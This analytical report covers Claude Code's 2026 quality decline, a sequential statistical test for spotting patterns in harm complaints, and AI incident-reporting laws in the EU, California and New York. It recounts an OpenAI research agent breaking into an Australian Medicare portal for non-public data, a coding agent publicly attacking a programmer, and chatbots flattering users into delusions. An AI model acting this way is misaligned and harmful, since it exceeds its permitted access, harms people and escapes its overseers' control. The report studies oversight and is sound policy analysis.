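The best-known user evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), she filed a public complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub in early April, with data analysis by Ben Vanik. Vanik had Claude write the full report and posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, which contain 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file).

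Claude read 6.6 files for each edit in the period up to 12 February, which the report calls good, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

The report also tried to explain the decline, linking it to a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing users the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. The report's own figures support him. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature whose length closely tracks the length of the text, so Vanik could estimate how much Claude was reasoning even when the text was hidden. The typical estimate was about 560 characters in the first days of March and 600 after the reasoning was hidden.

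The data match the confirmed causes poorly. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. They fell further in March, to around 2, which is consistent with that change. But the data include only the first week of the deletion bug and none of the period when the brevity instruction was in place.

An earlier change fits the February decline better. Cherny wrote that on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. If so, the good period came partly from an older model, so the report was partly comparing two models. Anthropic considered the new method generally better and did not list it among the mistakes in its postmortem.

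The baseline also rests on little data, because Vanik had lost most of his January logs. The good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the March period. Reads per edit fell 71%, from 21.8 to 6.3, between the first two weeks of data, both of which are in the report's good period. That is almost the same as the 70% drop the report presents as evidence of decline. The ratio evidently depends heavily on the work Claude is doing, and in early March Vanik's team had expanded from a few sessions at a time to ten or more.

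Some of the other numbers are weak evidence. A script that caught Claude trying to stop work early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but it seems to have been written in response to the problem, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was counting. The report also says that requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March. Its February figures are 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. Some February records are probably missing, which would make the increase look much larger than it was.

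Other measurements conflicted. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That is almost no decline, but a test of the models themselves could easily miss a fault in Claude Code.

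### Right about the symptom, wrong about the cause

Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, though the models themselves were not to blame. Many users believed instead that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude to save computing power.

In both postmortems, Anthropic denied deliberately degrading its models, and it had told users about the lower default effort in a message inside the program. But all three changes of 2026 were meant to save time, computing or words, so the suspicion that such savings had hurt quality was partly correct. Anthropic also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, though it attributed the Claude Code problems to specific technical causes. InfoQ (2026) quoted commenters who were unconvinced, including one who called latency, the stated reason for two of the changes, a convenient excuse.

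The session files don't settle the question. The report argued that Anthropic was rationing Claude's reasoning at busy times, because the typical length of that reasoning had begun to vary much more by hour of the day, with the longest hourly figure 8.8 times the shortest. The longest figure came from 13 blocks of reasoning at one in the morning. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio is about 2.6, matching the report's figure for the earlier period.

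Complaints about a real problem are easier to dismiss when users are wrong about its cause. Cherny was right about the hidden reasoning, but that did not explain why people were getting worse results. In the same reply he defended medium effort as the best balance for most users, and told those who wanted more reasoning to change the setting. One programmer answered that he had not known about the new default until the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic soon restored the higher default for everyone. According to Nolan, users said they felt "gaslit" by early responses implying that they were largely to blame. As a technology executive pointed out to LeadDev, the full explanation came on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change.

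Outsiders could compare old sessions with new ones, raise the effort setting to see whether the results improved, or give the same task to the model through the API. But they could not inspect Anthropic's servers, rerun its internal evaluations or find out how it chose between speed and quality. Anthropic published the share of requests that were misrouted in 2025, but did not report in its 2026 postmortem how many people each change affected.

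### What made the complaints usable

Anthropic said that users who sent feedback through the program or posted "specific, reproducible examples" allowed it to find and fix the 2026 problems. An engineer can use such an example to run the same task before and after a change.

Claude Code made such evidence unusually easy to collect. It stores a log of each session on the user's computer, so Vanik could study thousands of his own sessions without needing Anthropic's permission or exposing anyone else's conversations. Anthropic also publishes a numbered list of changes to the program, which lets users match a change in behaviour to a version. The users were mostly programmers who knew how to analyse a log. They were also paying customers, and some cancelled their subscriptions, which gave Anthropic another reason to listen.

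Most people affected by AI have none of this. An applicant rejected by a bank's scoring model may have only a letter, and no way to resubmit the application to last month's version of the model. Someone who regrets acting on a chatbot's advice may still have the transcript, but it won't show what instructions the company had given the model that day. Their complaints can be as accurate as Vanik's but are much harder for an engineer to test.

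### The changes Anthropic promised

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic said it would use more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the systems that serve the public, and build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters.

In April 2026 it reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised further changes:

- More of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
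- It would improve the automated tool that reviews its code. In a retrial, Opus 4.7 had found the deletion bug when given enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 had not.
- It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and test the effect of individual lines.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable would go through a longer trial and a gradual release.
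- It would explain product decisions through a new account on X and on GitHub.

The 2025 promises did not prevent the second episode, probably because they addressed server faults and the later mistakes were in Claude Code. The new promises address those mistakes more directly, but they still don't commit Anthropic to announcing every change to the system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for this because Anthropic publishes test scores obtained with earlier prompts.

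## A statistical test for patterns in individual reports

A single complaint from a rejected loan applicant proves little, because banks have good reasons to reject many applications. But several hundred complaints about the same bank might show that it rejects some kinds of applicant too often. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting such patterns as the complaints arrive.

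### What goes in and what comes out

The test covers one system at a time, such as a bank's loan algorithm or a vaccine. Whoever runs it needs:

- **Reports**, each with enough detail to show which groups the person belongs to.
- **A list of groups**, fixed in advance. Groups can overlap, so a report from a 30-year-old woman can count for women, for people aged 25 to 34, and for women of that age.
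- **Each group's share of the population**, meaning everyone who could have filed a report, such as all the bank's applicants.
- **Two settings**: the acceptable probability of a false alarm, and a factor β (beta) for how over-represented a group must be before it matters.

The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that a group's long-run share of the reports is less than β times its share of the population. If β is 1.5 and a group makes up 10% of applicants, the test checks for evidence that the group files more than 15% of the reports. It checks every group on the list and returns those it flags, if any.

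The test uses shares, so it doesn't require knowing how many people the system harmed or how many of them reported it. If publicity doubles the number of reports from every group, the shares stay the same. The yearly totals of Essure reports, by contrast, could rise because of publicity alone.

### Checking after every report

Whoever runs the test will want to check often, to catch a pattern early. An ordinary test with a 5% limit allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single check. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and someone who never stopped checking would be certain to get one eventually. A sequential test sets a stricter standard, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm within the limit however often anyone checks.

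Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and files 25 of the first 100 reports. One explanation is that the group's true share of reports is 10%, and another is that it is 20%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the reports are under the second explanation. Under that explanation, each report from the group is twice as probable (20% against 10%), and each report from anyone else is about 0.89 times as probable (80% against 90%). Multiplying these factors across all 100 reports gives a likelihood ratio of 2^25 × (0.8/0.9)^75, or about 4,900.

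The likelihood ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every report. Her money doubles if the report comes from the group and shrinks to 0.89 of its value if it doesn't. If the group's true share is 10%, these bets are fair, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 is 1, apart from rounding. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, by Ville's inequality. Raising the alarm only when the ratio reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. In the example, if every fourth report came from the group, the ratio would pass 20 at the 36th report.

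Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely, so Dai and colleagues divide the limit by the number of groups. With 100 groups, the ratio must reach 2,000 instead of 20. Because the ratio grows exponentially, this would delay the alarm in the example only from the 36th report to the 92nd.

The paper's "betting-style" test works like this gambler, except that it adjusts the size of its bets as reports come in. The paper also offers a sequential Z-test, which counts a group's reports and raises the alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a wide enough margin. In the example, a strict version of the Z-test would raise the alarm if at least 30 of the first 100 reports came from the group. A looser version, whose false-alarm guarantee is only approximate, would require 22.

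### When one group reports more readily

The calculation so far assumes that everyone is equally likely to report a given harm. If members of the group are instead twice as likely to report it as other people, their expected share of the reports is 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18%, even if they suffer no extra harm. If we compare 20% with 18% instead of 10%, the same 25 reports give a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Even a share of 25%, which fits the data best, gives a ratio of about 4, so the evidence that looked overwhelming under equal reporting is now weak.

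A group that suffered twice as much harm as everyone else and reported it at the normal rate would also file about 18% of the reports. An analyst can't distinguish these two situations using only the reports, however many arrive.

To deal with this, Dai and colleagues state how much reporting would have to vary to explain a result. They define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as its number of reports divided by its number of harmed people. Suppose this ratio is at most b times the ratio for the whole population. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, its risk must be at least β/b times the average. For instance, if b is 1.25 and β is 1.75, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. For the group that reports twice as readily, b is about 1.8, so a flag at a β of 1.8 or less would not show extra harm.

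A second formula estimates how common the harm is within the group. T is how often harmed members report and F is how often unharmed members do, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate in the population. The harmed share of the group is then at least (β − F)/(T − F). In the paper's example, β is 1.5, T is 2 and F is 1, so at least half the group has been harmed. That result assumes that harmed people report only twice as often as the average person. If the harm is rare and mainly its victims report it, T could easily be 1,000, and the minimum would fall to about 0.05%. The first formula is more useful for most AI harms because it requires a guess only about differences between groups.

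### Myocarditis after vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the CDC and FDA's database for American vaccines. COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Doctors first suspected this from individual cases in early 2021, and later analyses found that young men were most at risk. The researchers wanted to know how soon their test would have found the pattern.

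They took the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis and sorted them into 29 groups by age and sex. Government figures gave the vaccinated share for each age and each sex separately, so they multiplied the two to estimate the share for each combination. They set the false-alarm limit at 10% and fed in the reports in the order they had arrived. With β at 2, the tests flagged these groups:

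| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting-style | After 61 reports (23 March 2021) | After 241 reports (8 May) |
| Z-test, strict | After 69 reports (28 March) | After 530 reports (30 May) |
| Z-test, looser | After 34 reports (22 February) | After 256 reports (10 May) |

Raising β to 3 delayed the betting-style test's first flag only to the 80th report, on 5 April. The flag for the boys came later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

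This is an impressive result, but the researchers knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis. Someone watching 1,000 possible symptoms in all 29 groups would have to divide the false-alarm limit by 29,000. The betting-style test would then need a little more than twice as many reports, which is still manageable.

More seriously, the test compares a group's share of reports with its share of vaccinations and ignores how often its members normally fall ill. Myocarditis is more common in young men even without a vaccine, so if people reported every case that happened to follow an injection, young men would be over-represented even if the vaccine were harmless. Existing vaccine monitoring often uses the normal rate of the illness as its baseline. Later studies confirmed the vaccine's effect, so the flag was right in this case, but the test alone could not have ruled out young men's higher normal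 rate as the explanation.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second experiment used mortgage applications from 2019. Reporters at The Markup, a news organisation, had found that American lenders rejected applicants of some races more often than applicants of other races with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applications that three large lenders had rejected and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income.

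No reporting system existed for these applicants, so the researchers simulated three. In the first, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those with the worst finances did. In the second, everyone complained. The third reversed the first, so most complaints came from people with poor finances, whose rejections did not count as harm. The table shows the betting-style test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. "True risk" is how often the first group the test flagged suffered the harm, compared with the average applicant.

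| Who complains most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test usually found groups that really were at higher risk, even when most complaints were unfounded. With a higher β, it found worse-affected groups but took far longer. The paper therefore recommends starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid even on the same reports. The strict Z-test was much slower, and in the first simulation it raised no alarm at a β of 1.8 within 40,000 reports. The looser version was fastest but less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average risk of only 1.05, though this may be a misprint because it is far below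 the neighbouring results.

The test did well in the third simulation partly because the groups that complained most also tended to suffer more unjustified rejections, which might not be true at another lender. Some groups in the simulation filed up to 2.7 times as many complaints per harmed person as the average. With β at 1.2, the paper's formula then guarantees only that a flagged group's risk is at least 1.2/2.7, or 0.44 times the average, which is no evidence of harm.

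The simulated applicants also complained far more readily than real people probably would. If only one rejected applicant in a hundred filed a report, collecting 638 reports would require about 64,000 rejections.

### Lawsuits, politics and false reports

VAERS accepts reports from anyone. Overlawyered's *A vaccine database, contaminated* (2006) tells how James Laidler tested this by reporting that the influenza virus had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the system accepted the report.

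Lawsuits have distorted the database more than pranks have. *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006) describes a search of VAERS files for signs of litigation. In the years before 2004, most reports about nerve damage and about thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, were connected with lawsuits, as were many reports of autism. Lawyers reported their clients' cases to VAERS, which raised the number of reports, and people could then cite the increase as evidence for the lawsuits.

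People's politics also affect how readily they report. *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States* (Asch, Luo and Chen, 2024) analysed 620,456 reports. For each 10% increase in a state's Republican vote, the odds that a vaccinated person had a report of a severe reaction rose by 25%. Reports about flu vaccines showed no such pattern, which suggests that the difference comes from attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and not from health or access to the reporting system. If the trend holds over a gap of 30 percentage points, the odds would be nearly twice as high in the more Republican state (1.25 cubed is 1.95), so it is realistic that one group could report twice as readily as another. Because the study compared states, it can't show directly what individual Republicans and Democrats did.

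Official policy can change reporting too. In October 2026 the US health department, under the vaccine sceptic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would update vaccine monitoring and pay doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Jake Scott, a doctor, argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that the new system will produce worse evidence. If the payments raised reporting equally in every group, they wouldn't affect the test by Dai and colleagues. But groups who see doctors often, such as older people, would probably account for more of the extra reports.

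The test is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the group that makes up 10% of users files 10 of the first 100 reports. If campaigners then add ten false reports in the group's name, the likelihood ratio rises to about 26 and sets off the alarm. If the false reports came before any others, five in a row would be enough. An institution could also hide a real pattern by adding false reports from outside the group. In the original example, about 60 of these, spread evenly among the 100 real reports, would keep the ratio below 20.

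One enthusiastic reporter can have a similar effect without any dishonesty. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' comments on software that writes up notes of their appointments. Of 470 doctors, 415 sent no comments, and one sent 151 of the 467 received. About a sixth of the safety comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist complained a lot. This doesn't show that the software was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The sequential test assumes that each report is independent of the others, so it would wrongly count each of the specialist's complaints as separate evidence of a problem there.

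There are several defences, though none is complete:

- Counting each person once would have limited the sleep specialist's influence. It requires some proof of identity, which may discourage honest reporters.
- Waiting for a minimum number of reports prevents an alarm from a handful of early ones. Dai and colleagues did this for the looser Z-test, with minimums of 25 and 50.
- A higher β allows for greater differences in reporting, but the test then takes longer and misses smaller harms.
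- Investigators can check a random sample of reports in each group, to estimate how many are genuine. Vaccine experts already follow up serious VAERS reports, according to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination*.
- A comparison product can reveal a difference in reporting, as flu vaccines did for Asch and colleagues. If a group also files a quarter of the complaints about an unrelated product, it may simply complain more.

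Checking a sample of reports catches invented ones, but finding out how many harmed people didn't file a report requires information from outside the database, such as a survey or medical records.

### What a reporting channel needs

In their position paper on aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues describe a kind of reporting channel that could use such a test. Affected people must be able to report specific experiences with a particular system. A person or organisation must combine these reports over time to evaluate the system, and must act on certain results.

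Many existing channels stop after the first step. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Outside academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but according to the paper, these have led to no known enforcement or legislation. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for patterns across reports and have discovered several side effects that way.

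Who runs the channel affects what can be learned from the reports and what is done about them. A developer has the most information and can fix the fault itself, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. A hospital that buys an AI tool can change how its staff use it and put pressure on the supplier. An independent group can go to the press or to court, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and may lack the population shares the test depends on. The mortgage experiment was possible because American lenders must publish data about their applicants, whereas chatbot companies have no similar duty to describe their users.

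Dai and colleagues answer two main objections. The first is that reports are too biased, too easy to manipulate or too few to be useful. They reply that only a real system can show how bad these problems are, and that better design and statistical corrections can reduce them. This is a good argument for a trial but not yet for relying on the results. The study of medical scribes gives some early evidence. Doctors left written comments on only 0.93% of 50,123 appointments, yet they used them to report misspelt drug names, wrong doses and invented diagnoses. A missing comment didn't mean the note was accurate, though, since doctors could correct a mistake without reporting it.

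The second objection is that nobody has to act on the findings. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube recommendations that users regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study led to any changes. Independent projects also struggle to find lasting funding, and UberCheats, a browser extension that checked drivers' pay, no longer exists. The paper acknowledges that it can't guarantee a solution. More encouragingly, FairFare gathered drivers' data on ride-hailing pay and contributed to legislation.

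Dai and colleagues also argue that people affected by AI deserve a way to object to what it is already doing, regardless of how useful their reports are. People trying to make AI "democratic" usually ask the public what a model should do before it is released, but citizens of a democracy can also object to what their government is already doing.

### After a flag

A flag should start an investigation, because it shows only that a group is over-represented among the reports. A bank, for example, would then compare the group's applications with those of other people with similar incomes and debts. How much to do before the investigation ends depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. A company that can restore an earlier chatbot within a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025, may reasonably do so first and investigate afterwards, but withdrawing a vaccine on the same evidence could lead to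 deaths. A pattern may not create a legal duty to act, since *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that AI incidents are judged one at a time under existing frameworks.

The test can't detect harm that is spread evenly across all groups. If an update makes a chatbot worse for everyone, complaints may increase a hundredfold while each group's share stays the same. The groups don't have to be demographic, though. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, which could expose a manufacturing fault. Similarly, if Anthropic had grouped complaints about Claude in August 2025 by the server that handled each request, which only the company knew, misrouted requests would probably have stood out.

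Another way to look for harm that affects everyone is to follow the content of reports over time. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks the topics of Reddit posts and compares changes in them with the release dates of new models and products. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and analysts could have noticed this almost as it happened. But without usage data, they could not have told whether more people were using ChatGPT this way or more were writing about it.

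Smaller groups also take more reports to flag. If a group makes up 1% of users instead of 10%, and still files two and a half times its share of reports, the test needs about 400 reports instead of 36. A group that makes up 60% of users, however, can never file twice its share, so a test with β set at 2 would never flag it. The test also misses any group that the reports don't record. VAERS reports don't include race, for example, so the myocarditis experiment could not look for racial differences.

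Finally, some harmed people will never file a report. Someone whose chatbot has convinced him that he is a genius sees no reason to complain. His relatives could report the harm if the channel accepted reports from people who don't use the product, as the position paper suggests it might.

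## Reporting duties in European and American law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to the government. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, but each law defines reportable incidents differently, and much of what chatbot users and their families describe falls outside these definitions.

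### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending hacked an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

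OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

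OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to tell the agency, and nine more days passed before the top of the government heard about it. The portal presumably stayed vulnerable for most of that time, and someone with worse intentions could have found the same flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" and called its method of notification unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

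A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to send the email by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because these limits start only when the company discovers the problem, and how soon that happens depends on how hard it looks.

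Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he thought its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator with power to penalise companies that don't "rapidly" disclose cybersecurity incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government accepted, which was only to "consider" mandatory reporting. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) nevertheless presents it as settled.

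### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main reporting duty on the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under Article 73, the provider must report any serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to:

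- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident once it finds that its system caused or probably caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

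Reports normally go to a national regulator. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. When the same company builds both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the European Commission's AI Office now supervises the product, with some exceptions. If such a product is high-risk, the company reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national regulator.

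The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The date for uses such as hiring and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. AI inside products such as medical devices gets an extra 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

Three other provisions started earlier. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a regulator that someone has broken the Act, even if they have not used the system or suffered harm. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete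 risk across the EU. The amendments appear to have left the starting date for complaints and alerts at 2 August 2026.

A complaint or an alert can prompt an investigation but doesn't guarantee one. Under the amended Act, the AI Office "may" use its powers after a complaint. It can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of how a system works and order the company to keep its records. The AI Office must publish its enforcement decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. But the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information, and it creates no public database of incident reports like MAUDE, the American database for medical devices.

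### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California State Assembly staff described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

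- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

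A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for each violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

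Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's reports optional.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. An incident reported only by a member of the public will be missing from the summary unless the office chooses to review it.

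| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers | Developers of frontier models |
| Who else may | Anyone may complain of a breach of the Act | Anyone may report a critical safety incident |
| What counts | Four kinds of serious harm, including to one person's health | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm |
| Deadline | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
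| Who reads the reports | A national regulator or the AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services |
| What the government publishes | Enforcement decisions | An anonymous annual summary |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred, so they still influence when this shorter deadline starts. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

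The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable under SB 53, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would also be hard to fit into the EU's definition, unless it broke a law protecting fundamental rights. Both laws could therefore fail to cover the kind of incident that persuaded Australia's government to legislate.

### One family's report under each law

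Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for months, comes to believe it is sentient, and ends up in hospital with psychosis. His family has the transcripts and wants to report what happened.

The family could complain under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act. They would have to argue that the company broke the Act, not just that the chatbot did harm. Their best argument may be that the chatbot violated the Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. This would be hard to argue if the chatbot had only agreed with everything he wrote.

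For a product like ChatGPT, the AI Office would decide whether to investigate. A national regulator that suspects a violation can send the office a reasoned request. The office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why, but the amended text sets no such deadline for answering a family.

The episode could well meet the definition of a serious incident, because psychosis that requires hospital treatment is serious harm to health and the word "indirectly" is broad. But an ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. Article 55 might apply if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models. The developer would first have to hear about the case and then judge whether its model had led to the illness. The company would thus make the first decision about its own product, as Essure's manufacturer did when it found about 1% of complaints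 reportable.

In California, the family could use the state's portal, but their report would not match any of the four kinds of incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, one illness is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that flatters a user is not obviously out of its developer's control. The deception clause covers only models that deceive their developer, so it would not apply to a chatbot that misled a user. The portal must also include a field for the date of the incident, which is hard to give for a delusion that grew over months. Nobody in the state government would have to review the report or reply.

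The answer would be the same if 500 families reported similar cases, because the law counts casualties only from a single incident, and flattery isn't one of the three kinds of conduct that can make an incident catastrophic. New York's law would probably exclude the family for similar reasons. The family could still complain to the company, since SB 53 requires developers to publish a way to contact them. They could also go to a lawyer, as the families suing OpenAI have done.

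### Ten incidents and eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rules for flagging AI incidents catch the ones they should. It develops eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten real incidents.

Assessors apply eight criteria in order. They first determine whether AI was a causal factor and whether the incident falls within the scope of the rules. Under the third criterion, certain events, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, immediately receive the highest level of priority, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Under the fourth, assessors judge incidents with the same root cause together. The fifth covers the type and severity of harm, on a five-level scale. The last three cover whether the problem is spreading across borders, whether it has done irreversible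 damage in more than one country, and whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: coordinate internationally | State-backed hackers using Claude Code; mass sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian-funded influence campaigns; a Russian network planting disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert: share information | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
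| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The researchers tested their own framework on ten incidents that they chose and classified themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Their criticisms of the EU and Californian laws come from comparing the laws' wording with what they learned in this exercise, not from applying the laws to the ten incidents in the same way.

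The result for psychological harm is also less secure than it looks. An incident that doesn't trigger the third criterion must reach severity level 4 to qualify as "escalate". Gomez and colleagues write that the psychological cases and the deepfakes qualified because they judged many small harms together. But they also write that neither reached level 4 in any category by the scale's numerical descriptions, and that the framework has no way to combine several scores of 3. If so, the framework as written should have missed both, and they qualified only through the researchers' judgement.

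The paper identifies four features of current laws that lead them to miss incidents:

1. **Waiting for harm.** Most triggers require an injury, even when the danger is obvious earlier. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require countries to report a single case of smallpox. SB 53 is even stricter about stolen weights than the paper says. The paper gives property damage as enough to make a theft reportable, but that wording comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. The reporting duty requires death or bodily injury.
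2. **Judging incidents one at a time.** At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. One image might count as a moderate harm, while the total was severe. EU rules for banks already require them to combine computer failures with the same root cause.
3. **Thresholds that nobody can apply.** A developer can't easily tell from its data whether it has caused "serious harm" to someone's health. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude almost everything. The EU's banking rules use intermediate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.
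4. **Looking for events.** Some harms have no beginning, end or single incident to report.

### Standing conditions and tolerances

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for this last kind of harm, which is continuing and spread over many people. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. As evidence of its scale, they cite OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this is not a count of people harmed by chatbots.

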